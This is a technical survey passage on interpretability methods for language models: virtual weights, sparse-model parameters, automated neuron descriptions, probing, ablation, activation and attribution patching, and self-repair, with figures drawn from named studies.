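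A language model can have a large connection that only makes its predictions worse. One model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". Its largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any output token leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The effectiveness of this weight is about a thousandth of that of the best connections from "IN", which lead to capitalized endings such as "T" and "E". An imperfect transcoder can't explain the harmful connection, because it runs directly from token to token.

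Large weights can also be useful. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest virtual weights lead to the East Asian full stop and to byte tokens that begin Chinese characters. These connections are among its most helpful, and its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as "European". A token list made from this feature's output vector would be accurate. Another feature responds to word endings in French and other European languages, but its list would start with Arabic-script tokens, and those connections are ineffective and harmful. Turner and colleagues found nothing in the size of the weights to distinguish the two cases.

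Reading weights can be just as misleading. A third feature activates on line breaks in lists of code declarations. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but these hardly matter because attention brings in an almost equal and opposite contribution from positions. The line-break token has a weakly positive weight far down the token list, so a researcher who read only the top would miss the token that activates the feature. Attention brings in similar evidence of code on line breaks and on other whitespace, but the other whitespace tokens have the strongest negative weights, which keep the feature off on those tokens.

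### How many connections the model needs

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights in order of effectiveness, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. They measured loss in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A rise of 0.01 nats means that the probability of the correct next token is about 1 per cent lower on average. They also estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights. The share of connections that "matter" depends heavily on the criterion:

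| Criterion | Share of virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Helpful on average, however slightly | 47.6% |
| Kept when pruning costs about 0.01 nats | 30% |
| Kept when pruning costs about 0.07 nats | 15% |
| Needed for 99% of the total helpfulness | 13.6% |
| Needed for 90% of the total helpfulness | 2.4% |

The last two rows add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so they may not predict the effect of removing all but the most effective ones together. When Turner and colleagues kept only the most effective 1 per cent, the model's performance became much worse.

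These results suggest that a connection picked at random is unlikely to be important, because most connections visible in the weights can be removed with little effect. But the remaining 15 per cent of the 331 million is still about 50 million connections, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better way of ranking these weights would not help much, and that researchers need different units. Some already look for such units by decomposing the weight matrices.

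The size of a virtual weight was a poor guide to whether to keep it. At every level of pruning, removing the smallest weights first raised the loss far more than removing the least effective first. Effectiveness was a better but imperfect guide. In a separate sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, and the best in each group of connections were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed.

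### Single weights in sparse models

Interference might be less of a problem in models trained to have few connections. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied two small transformers in which 98 to 99 per cent of the weights are zero, and two ordinary, dense ones. They analysed single parameters in the MLP layers, such as one entry of a neuron's reading vector, which is a smaller unit than a virtual weight.

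For each nonzero weight, the researchers set the weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short computer functions, each meant to pick out those positions. To test a function, the researchers restored the weight only at the positions the function picked out and called the share of lost accuracy that came back the recovery. They then restored the weight only at the other positions and called the share that came back the inverse. The function's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse.

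If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004, and restoring it only at the positions a function picks lowers the loss by 0.00036, the function's recovery is 0.9. A function that picked half of all positions at random would have a recovery of about 0.5. A weight counted as interpretable if some function had a recovery of at least 0.75 and picked no more than half of the positions.

| Model | Interpretable on the text used to write the functions | Interpretable on new text | Reliably interpretable on ten new samples |
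|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, children's stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, children's stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, mixed text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The dense models' results mostly disappeared under stricter testing, so many of their apparent explanations fitted only the text that produced them. The choice of language model changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but didn't change the ranking of the four models. Pythia's neurons may still be interpretable despite its 0.4 per cent result, because a concept in a dense model is usually a direction spread over many entries of the residual stream. A single entry of a reading vector may therefore mean nothing even if the whole vector has a clear meaning.

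One weight in the Python model shows how much the result depends on the kind of description that researchers allow. The weight stops the model from closing a string too early. When the functions could use only the current token, the best one scored −0.98. A negative score means that the weight made predictions worse, on balance, at the positions the function chose. The same quotation mark token can open or close a string, so no list of tokens could express the weight's role. When the functions could also use the eight previous tokens, the score rose to 0.83. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their functions still can't express meanings, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, so their rates are probably too low.

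The researchers also studied whole neurons. One neuron in the sparse story model appears, from its activations, to detect speech verbs such as "whispered" and "announced", and it has strongly negative values on "is" and "are". It has 86 nonzero input weights. Of the 20 with the strongest effects, six raise its value on speech verbs, three lower it on verbs like "thought" and "believed", one lowers it on "would" and "could", seven respond to commas and full stops, and three respond to narrower patterns, such as the word "as". The recorded activations can't separate these contributions because they combine them into one number. But the researchers could assign the roles only by removing each weight and running the model on stories, and some of the 20 descriptions scored below 0.75. The other 66 weights had effects too small to measure.

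## What recorded activations and probes add, and where they mislead

Recording a neuron's activations on a large body of text produces millions of numbers, which a person or another model has to condense into a description.

### From activating passages to a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) ran the project mentioned earlier, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 explained GPT-2's neurons from the passages that activated them most. To test an explanation, they gave GPT-4 only the explanation and some text and had it guess the neuron's activation on each token, a step called simulation. The explanation's score depended on the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

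According to OpenAI's summary of the project, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people. The summary also mentions a limit that a better explainer would not remove. A neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or help to count sentences, and the passages that activate it would look the same in both cases.

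Most later methods keep this design, as the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) notes, but change how they choose the passages or test the description.

Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, tested which words in a passage are needed to activate a neuron. Their program cuts each passage down to the shortest stretch that still produces at least half of the original activation. It then blanks out the remaining words one at a time to see which ones matter, and replaces the ones that do with likely alternatives. It found a neuron that fires on "except" when a word such as "everyone" comes before it. But they built the description of each neuron from ten of its 20 most activating passages and tested it on the other ten, so their results provide little evidence about the neuron's weaker activations.

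### Scores that miss wrong descriptions

A description of a neuron can be too broad or too narrow. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a unit that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a neuron behaves this way on a text of 1,000 tokens that contains "stop" ten times, three times after "don't", once after "won't" and six times elsewhere. Its activation is 1 on the four that follow "don't" or "won't" and 0 on every other token. A description's recall is the share of the neuron's firings that fit it, and its precision is the share of fitting tokens on which the neuron fires. The mean difference is the neuron's average activation on fitting tokens minus its average on the rest.

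| Description | Recall | Precision | Mean difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 100% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 75% | 100% | 0.999 | 0.87 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Reading only the activating passages and checking whether the description fits them measures recall, which alone can't distinguish the broad description from the correct one. The mean difference hardly distinguishes the narrow description from the correct one.

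Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned this idea into two checks. One randomly deletes half of the labels that mark where a concept is present, making the concept too narrow. The other adds false labels, making it too broad. A reliable score should fall both times. Only five of 18 scoring methods passed: correlation, cosine similarity, and three measures that combine precision with recall. Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing as necessary but not sufficient.

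Even correlation failed when they calculated it on a mixture of top-activating and random text, the sampling they attribute to Bills and colleagues. In the example, if a researcher scores the description "stop" on the four firings and a random 96 of the other 996 tokens, there is about a 54 per cent chance that the sample contains none of the six other uses of "stop", in which case the description gets a perfect score.

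Tests on newly written sentences can have the same weakness. For ROTATE's faithfulness test, Avrahamy and colleagues instructed a language model to make the non-matching sentences "completely unrelated" to the description. A sentence about cooking would be a valid control for "stop", but it would not show that the neuron ignores "stop" in "bus stop". Using near misses like this one would make the test harder.

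### Several descriptions for one neuron

A single description fits a polysemantic neuron poorly. If a neuron's activations for different concepts fall in separate ranges, as *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reported, the passages that activate it most may contain only the concept with the highest range. In Avrahamy and colleagues' comparison, ROTATE did best on passages outside the top 100, which is consistent with this problem. For a gated neuron, researchers also need to examine negative activations, and each sign can come from two combinations of gate and input values.

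*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that takes 1,000 passages from the top 1 per cent by average activation, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and has a language model describe each group. The 2023 project had labelled one neuron in GPT-2 XL possibly monosemantic, but it turned out to respond to quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and the articles "a" and "an", among other things.

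To test a description, the researchers generated text that fits it and calculated the AUC, the probability that such a text activates the neuron more than a control text does. Guessing would give 0.5. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of the five descriptions averaged 0.85, against 0.64 for the single descriptions from 2023. This comparison is unfair because the best of five attempts will usually beat one. Even with descriptions written for other neurons, the best of five averaged 0.65. Averaged over all five, the real descriptions scored 0.65 and the replacements 0.52. So the descriptions do contain information about the neuron, but a typical one is no better than the older single description. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average was only 0.52.

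AUC also failed Oikarinen and colleagues' checks. In the "stop" example, the description that leaves out "won't" would have an AUC of almost 1.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of descriptions vary. A language model drafts broad explanations, another call splits them into single conditions, and a clustering program groups similar conditions. The method then rewrites one condition from each group up to five times, using simulation scores as feedback. Rewriting raised the correlations by 0.05 to 0.10, to final values between 0.39 and 0.66. Squaring these values gives the share of variation the descriptions account for, about 15 to 44 per cent. Some of the shortfall may come from the simulating model rather than the descriptions.

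Liu and colleagues found about five concepts per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and just over two in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. They studied only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each chosen layer, and these may not be typical. The count may also overstate how many unrelated meanings a neuron has. The three descriptions of one Llama neuron are the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for an institution, and towns anywhere in the world, each of which includes the one before it. The process can also lose meanings. For another neuron, the first draft began with words like "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the six final descriptions mentions calculation.

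### A different body of text, a different meaning

All these methods depend on the text that the researchers choose. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that different datasets can each provide what looks like good evidence for a different meaning of the same neuron in BERT, an older language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets and bags.

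Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four collections of text. Both people found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets made up of the sentences that most activated a neuron, against 14 per cent of randomly drawn sets. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. But patterns appeared just as often for random directions in the model's vector space as for neurons, in 82 per cent of sets. A clear theme among a neuron's top sentences is therefore weak evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit.

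The explanation is partly geometric. Suppose a neuron's activation is the first entry of a two-dimensional vector, Quora sentences lie around (0, 4), Wikipedia sentences lie around (0, −4), and neighbouring sentences have similar subjects. The sentences that activate the neuron most might be at (3, 4) and (2.9, 4.1) in Quora, and at (3, −4) and (2.8, −3.9) in Wikipedia. Each pair shares a subject because its two sentences are close together, even if the first entry has nothing to do with either subject. In BERT, a simple classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from using its vector, so the collections do occupy different regions.

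Pooling the collections would not solve the problem, because the top ten sentences from two combined collections would usually all come from one of them. The ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38 per cent of comparisons between two collections. In the rest, every top-ten sentence from one collection activated the neuron more than any from the other. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets.

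Their "neurons" were entries of BERT's final hidden vector at a special token that stands for the whole sentence. The figure of 2.5 patterns may not apply to the hidden units of an MLP layer, which might behave differently because each has its own nonlinearity. The dependence on text applies to MLP neurons too. The PRISM researchers, who studied them, acknowledge that their descriptions are tied to the text they used and may miss rare patterns.

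### Behaviour that the text never triggers

Activation-based methods cannot describe a neuron that no recorded passage activates. This is the strongest reason for wanting a method that needs no text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that such a method helped with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B that Neuronpedia listed as "dead" because no recorded text had activated them. In some autoencoders, up to 29 per cent of features were dead.

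The researchers sampled 1,850 of these features and listed the tokens each one would promote or suppress. They used vocabulary projection and TokenChange, which forces a feature to a high value on a few random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. From these lists they generated as many as 1,600 prompts per feature, some written as sentences by a language model and others random combinations of the listed tokens. Among the features that read the residual stream, 62 per cent activated on at least one of their prompts, but only 9 per cent of those in MLP layers did. In 73 per cent of the successful cases, the prompt was just a start-of-text marker and one token.

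A feature's output direction can therefore help find an input that activates it, even when a large body of text contains none. But with up to 1,600 attempts, some features may have fired by luck, and one-token prompts are unlike ordinary text. The experiment doesn't show that the revived features ever affect real use of the model. It also tested features rather than neurons, and the low rate in MLP layers gives little reason to expect the same method to revive most of the dead neurons that Voita and colleagues found in OPT.

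### What activates a neuron and what it changes

An accurate account of when a neuron fires may not show what the neuron does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, a study of the explanations from the 2023 project, tested whether each neuron fired on all and only the text its explanation described, and whether changing the neuron affected how the model handled that concept. Even the explanations GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates and "little to no causal efficacy".

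Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested both inputs and outputs in their work on Llama neurons, described earlier. The input test compares sentences that fit a description with unrelated ones, so an irrelevant description should pass about half the time. In the output test, they set the neuron's activation to several high and low values at every token while the model continued short prompts such as "I think". They did the same with two other neurons. A language model then had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the description. Guessing would succeed 33 per cent of the time.

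| Source of the description | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Activating passages | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| Transluce's descriptions, chosen from several candidates | 89.8% | 39.0% |
| Vocabulary projection | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| TokenChange | 74.0% | 43.8% |
| Passages and projection, described together | 86.7% | 40.7% |
| Passages, projection and TokenChange, described together | 86.2% | 41.8% |
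| The same three, with separate descriptions joined | 84.9% | 44.6% |

Descriptions based on activating passages better predicted what activates a neuron, while those based on its weights better predicted its effect on the output. Neither predicted that effect well, and the passage-based descriptions scored less than four points above guessing. As expected, weight projection did worst in the early layers.

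*Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, the group's blog post about the work, reports that a combination of all three methods beat each single method on both tests. This was true of the autoencoder features in Gemma, where the combination scored 67 and 65 per cent and no single method reached 57 on either test. But the claim doesn't hold for the neurons, where Transluce's descriptions had the best input score and projection alone had the best output score. The combination was a good compromise for neurons, about five points behind Transluce's descriptions on the input test and one point behind projection on the output test.

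The output test may also favour projection, because forcing a neuron to an extreme value everywhere makes its output vector, which projection describes, unusually prominent. In ordinary text, the neuron's activation may be small or have the opposite sign.

One Gemma feature activates on words like "election", "inauguration" and "funeral", and promotes "day", "week" and "year". Together, the two lists suggest that it helps to produce phrases such as "election year", which neither list reveals alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared activation-based descriptions of 100 features with descriptions based on projected tokens. By hand, they judged 41 per cent of the pairs similar and 23 per cent complementary, as in this example. In another 23 per cent, the projected tokens suggested a more general version of the same concept, and 13 per cent had no clear relation. All 100 features had descriptions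 that passed both tests, so disagreement may be more common among other features.

Newer tools keep the two descriptions separate. *ADAG* (2026) uses one prompt to describe the text that activates a neuron and another to describe which continuations it promotes or suppresses on a given set of inputs. The second description uses the neuron's measured contributions on real inputs, so it avoids the artificial activations of the forcing test.

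### Probing for single neurons

The methods so far start with a neuron and look for its meaning. Probing starts with a property, such as whether a verb is in the past tense, and looks for neurons that carry it. A researcher labels many words with the property, records the activations a₁, a₂, … on each word, and trains a classifier that calculates

score = β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + … + b

and predicts "past tense" if the score is positive. A common way to find the important neurons is to rank them by the absolute size of their weights β. These are the probe's weights, learned from labelled text, and are not part of the language model.

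Ranking neurons by probe weight can mislead even when the probe is accurate. Suppose neurons A and B always have the same activation, and the probe needs a total weight of 1.2 on the two. Most probes penalize the sum of squared weights, which is smallest if each neuron gets 0.6. A neuron C with a weight of 0.8 then ranks above both, although A would have had a weight of 1.2 without B. A neuron with activations ten times smaller also needs a weight ten times larger to contribute as much, so the ranking depends on activation scale.

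A probe may also memorize words instead of detecting the property. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to check for this. In a control task, the researcher gives each word a random label, so that "cat" might always be 1 and "table" always 0, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real property minus the accuracy on the random labels. If accuracy is 95 per cent on tense and 90 per cent on the random labels, selectivity is only 5 points, and the probe may be predicting tense mostly by memorizing words.

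*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) showed that a good probe does not necessarily give a good ranking of neurons. The neurons in this study were the 768 entries of the hidden vectors in multilingual versions of BERT, not MLP units. The paper compared three ranking methods. Linear ranks neurons by their weights in a probe like the one above. Gaussian adds neurons one at a time, choosing whichever most improves a probe that assumes normally distributed activations. Probeless trains no classifier and ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between classes, such as past-tense and present-tense words.

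Earlier studies had judged each ranking of neurons with the probe that produced it. Antverg and Belinkov tried every ranking with both probes, in 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. In about half of them, one probe with a random ranking, or even a reversed one, beat the other probe with its own best neurons. The Gaussian probe was often more accurate, but its selectivity was lower, so part of its advantage came from memorizing words. With small sets of neurons, the Linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own.

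### Information that the model does not use

Antverg and Belinkov then tested whether the model used the neurons each ranking placed highest. To turn a present-tense word into a past-tense one, they shifted each selected neuron by a multiple of the difference between its average activations for the two tenses. They counted a success if the model's prediction changed only in the targeted property, as when "makes" became "made". The table shows the success rate in layer 12 at the point where shifting more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons in brackets.

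| Property | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The Gaussian ranking, which gave the best small sets of neurons for probing, did worst here. Probeless usually trailed the other two rankings in probing, but here it had the highest success rate in most cases and usually needed the fewest neurons. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a representation contains overlaps with the information the model uses but isn't identical to it.

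The test favored Probeless, though, because Probeless ranks neurons by the difference between their averages, and the intervention shifted each neuron in proportion to that difference. The neurons it selected therefore moved further than the others, which could explain some of their larger effect. The comparison between the Linear and Gaussian rankings doesn't have this problem.

More recent studies find similar gaps in whole residual stream vectors. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a linear probe trained on the model's final-layer residual stream, using trials in which the model had given the wrong answer. In one setting, the probe found the right answer 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for guessing among about 50 candidates. The model's own readout, the unembedding matrix, is also linear apart from normalization, but it didn't select the right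 answer in these trials.

Some of what a probe finds may come from the input rather than from the model's computation. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that the complete input determines a deterministic model's activations, so they cannot contain information absent from the input. It addresses this by comparing the probe with baselines that try to reconstruct the same information without the probe. If a classifier given only the words predicts tense as well as one given a neuron's activations, those activations add little evidence that the model represents tense.

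*Beyond Decodability* (2026) instead predicts the activations from the properties. For a single neuron, this would mean predicting its activation from tense, word length, word frequency and other properties together. If past-tense verbs in the text tend to be longer, an ordinary probe for tense might succeed with a neuron that responds only to length. The reversed probe could show that tense adds nothing to the prediction once length is included. But the result is still a correlation, and it depends on which properties the researcher thought to include.

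Researchers have to change the activations to find out whether the model uses what a probe detects. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) trains a probe to tell whether a question asks if A causes B or if B causes A, checks it against shuffled labels, and then removes or swaps the relevant direction inside the model. In *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), linear probes recovered running counts and positions from two models, accounting for 99.98 per cent of the variation. The researchers treated this only as a sign of where to look, and used activation patching to test whether the models used the information. In one task, patching the full vector at layer 26 of Qwen2.5-7B restored 76 per cent of the original effect. Patching only a learned part of the vector restored 34 per cent, and patching a random part of the same size restored less than 2 per cent.

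## What ablation and activation patching establish

In ablation and activation patching, researchers change a neuron's activation while the model runs to test whether the output depends on it. The result depends on the value they insert and on how later layers respond to it.

### Zero, mean and resampled values

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.1 on some prompt and averages 2.0 over a body of text. Its fixed factor w_out · u_t for the correct next token is 0.5, so on the direct path the neuron adds 2.1 × 0.5 = 1.05 to that token's logit. For resample ablation, suppose the neuron's activation on another input is 1.2 or 2.8.

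| Ablation | New activation | Fall in the logit | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1.05 | What does the neuron's whole output add? |
| Mean | 2.0 | 0.05 | What does it add here beyond its usual output? |
| Resample | 1.2 or 2.8 | 0.45 or −0.35 | What if it responded as it does to some other text? |

This neuron acts almost like a constant. Zero ablation suggests that the model may rely on that constant, while mean ablation suggests that the neuron carries little information about the prompt. Averaged over many inputs, resampling has the same direct effect as mean ablation, but its total effect can differ because later layers are nonlinear and respond to each inserted value separately.

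An ablation can also do damage that has little to do with the neuron's role. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes deletion, which removes information about the input, from spoofing, which inserts misleading information. If a neuron's activation is 3 for past-tense verbs and −3 for present-tense ones, resampling may give later layers the present-tense value for a past-tense verb. Replacing the activation with its mean, 0, avoids this, but later layers may never have received that value before.

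Their alternative, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant that changes the model's predictions least. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, because the damage from a random replacement is an average over constants, none of which does less damage than the best one. They tested it on indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" with "Anna". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 33 per cent as much as mean ablation. By their definition, the extra damage from the other three methods was spoofing. The components were attention heads and whole MLP layers, so the proportions for single neurons may differ.

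Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared ablation methods on smaller units, the individual entries of attention heads' outputs. Mistral 7B normally predicted the next token correctly 60 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 50 per cent when they replaced a random half of these units with mean values, 48 per cent with zeros, and 18 to 27 per cent with values from random or generated text. Zero and the mean did about equally well because most of the units had activations centred on zero. This explanation would not apply to an MLP neuron with an average activation of 2.0.

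### Copying an activation between prompts

Activation patching replaces a neuron's activation on one prompt with its activation on another prompt, chosen to differ in one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in" as the clean prompt and "The Louvre is in" as the corrupted prompt. A researcher copies the neuron's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and lets the later layers recompute. The usual score is the logit of the right answer ("Rome") minus the logit of the wrong one ("Paris").

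If the score is 3.0 on the clean prompt, −1.0 on the corrupted prompt and 0.2 after patching, then

restored share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (0.2 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.3

The copied activation restores 30 per cent of the difference between the two runs. The shares restored by different neurons need not add up to 100 per cent, and a share can be negative or greater than 100 per cent.

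Patching reveals only neurons that respond to the difference between the prompts. Patching a neuron that detects English text would have no effect in this example, though ablating it might ruin the answer. Patching from an Italian version of the prompt could reveal that neuron, but not those that distinguish the Colosseum from the Louvre. The results also may not hold for prompts that weren't tested, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend trying several kinds of corruption.

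The score can also mislead, because the model strongly favours "Paris" in the corrupted run, and a patch that merely disrupts the model may lower the logit of "Paris" and appear to restore the right answer. Checking the two logits separately would expose this. Probabilities have a different problem, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability.

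Copying clean values into the corrupted run, or denoising, tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted values into the clean run and tests whether the original activation is necessary to maintain it. Suppose neurons A and B feed a later neuron that produces the answer. Patching A alone gives these results:

| What the later neuron needs | Clean A into the corrupted run | Corrupted A into the clean run |
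|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | no effect | breaks the answer |
| Either A or B | restores the answer | no effect |

A researcher who tested only one direction would miss A in one of the two circuits. The six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found for words after "an" resemble the second circuit, since the strongest neuron produced much of the effect alone, but removing it hardly changed the model's behavior.

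Patching a neuron's clean activation into a corrupted run can show that the neuron is sufficient to restore an output, but not which earlier components it depends on. In Heimersheim and Nanda's imaginary circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination. Patching in the neuron's clean activation restores "Prize" even if the head's output is still corrupted, because the activation already includes the head's contribution. Noising, which patches corrupted activations into a clean run, would show that the head is necessary.

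### Estimating the effect from gradients

Testing every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B at every position of a ten-token prompt would take about 4.6 million runs. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, which calculates how much the score would change for a tiny change in each activation. If a neuron's activation is a in the run being patched and a′ in the other run, then

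estimated effect = (a′ − a) × gradient of the score at a

The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly with a. Suppose the score depends on a only through a later ReLU neuron that outputs ReLU(a − 1), and that a is 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run. Copying the clean value into the corrupted run raises the score by 2, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Copying the corrupted value into the clean run lowers the score by 2, but the gradient at 3 is 1, so the estimated fall is 3.

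The accuracy of attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching, varies a lot. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the method's estimates with real patching for connections between model components and found an R² of only 0.27. On average, the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. The method can also miss important parts of a model altogether. *AtP* (2024) identifies two causes: saturated attention, where a small change has almost no effect, and large positive and negative effects that cancel. Even so, attribution patching did better than the other fast approximations in that study.

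We might expect the error to come from the curve of the neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that it comes mainly from the network after the neuron. The curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They therefore add a second term to the estimate:

½ × (a′ − a)² × second derivative of the score at a

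If the score is a² and the activation goes from 1 to 3, the real change is 8. The gradient gives 2 × 2 = 4, and the correction adds ½ × 4 × 2 = 4. The first estimate is probably unreliable when the correction is large relative to it, and here the two are equal. The correction would not help in the ReLU example, where the second derivative is zero at both ends, but splitting the change into smaller steps would. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version with five steps reduced the error by up to 82 per cent.

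Researchers may not need to correct every attribution patching estimate. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error in GPT-2, so running activation patching on those four would remove most of it.

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) changed the gradient by treating some of the network's nonlinear steps as constants during the backward pass. They compared estimates for MLP layer outputs in GPT-2 Large with real patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. Estimates from ordinary attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the real effects, and RelP's had 0.956. This was the largest gap in their comparisons, but RelP also did better in the other models they tried.

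### Compensation by later layers

Removing an important part of a model may do little damage because later layers make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in *The Hydra Effect*, using 1,209 factual prompts and a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. They replaced each layer's output with its output on other prompts, then compared the resulting fall in the top token's logit with the layer's direct contribution to that logit.

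For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer lowered the top token's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution. The fall should have been at least that large, since an ablation could also disrupt later layers. Compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where later changes restored about 70 per cent of the loss, so ablating a layer that directly added 1.0 to the logit might lower it by only 0.3. Part of the restoration came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before, and part came from late MLP layers that normally lower the top token's logit and now lowered it less. Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the model, could not explain this, since the model had trained without it.

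Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied smaller components, individual attention heads, on a million tokens of general text. They define self-repair as the difference between the change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but its size varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the contribution lost by removing the head.

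Possibly 30 per cent of it came from normalization rather than from any part that took over the head's work. Removing a head tends to make the residual stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything else in the stream. If S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

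With an original logit of 15, a ratio of 1.02 and a lost contribution of 0.5, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2 per cent increase in scale therefore offsets more than half of the loss. The ratio also depends on the type of ablation. For one attention head in a small Pythia model, on the tokens where it contributed most, the ratio was above 1 in 91 per cent of cases with resample ablation and in every case with zero ablation. A single neuron usually writes much less to the residual stream than a head does, so this effect should be smaller for most neurons. Exceptions include entropy neurons, which act mainly through normalization.

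Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts that seem to respond to an ablation were already opposing the removed part. This would give self-repair one clear explanation, which Rushing and Nanda thought unlikely. Ahmad and colleagues studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged whether statements were true. In each, one or two MLP neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a single neuron in layer 18 did so. Replacing its activation with the one from a matching statement with the opposite truth value reduced the combined margin in favour of the right answers from 7.78 to 3.67.

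They then varied the strength of this intervention. On their scale, +1 is the neuron's normal activation, 0 is the midpoint between its values on the true and false statements, and −1 is its value on the opposite statement. They fitted a straight line to the contribution of each of 81 later units:

contribution = constant + slope × position on the scale

The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 units and negative for 52 of them. A unit with a negative slope opposes the verdict more when the signal from the earlier neuron is stronger. One Llama neuron's contribution rose from −0.10 to +0.25 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal. In an ordinary ablation study, this neuron would look like a backup that had switched on, although its contribution had the same linear relationship to the signal throughout.

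The scale also shows why standard ablations are hard to compare. If the earlier neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one, mean ablation sets both to 2 and removes the difference between them. Zero ablation sets both to 0, which is below either original value. This puts the true statement at −2 on the scale, more than reversing the signal, and the false statement at +2, strengthening it.

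Ahmad and colleagues' account fits the late MLP layers in the Hydra study, which lowered the top token less after an ablation, but it doesn't establish that all self-repair works this way. They tested only one task in the four large models, and they chose the later units because their token lists contained words related to truth or falsity. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the line, all with negative slopes. The similarity between the earlier neuron's output weights and a later unit's reading weights partly predicted the size of the slope, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82, but not its sign.

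### When two parts change together

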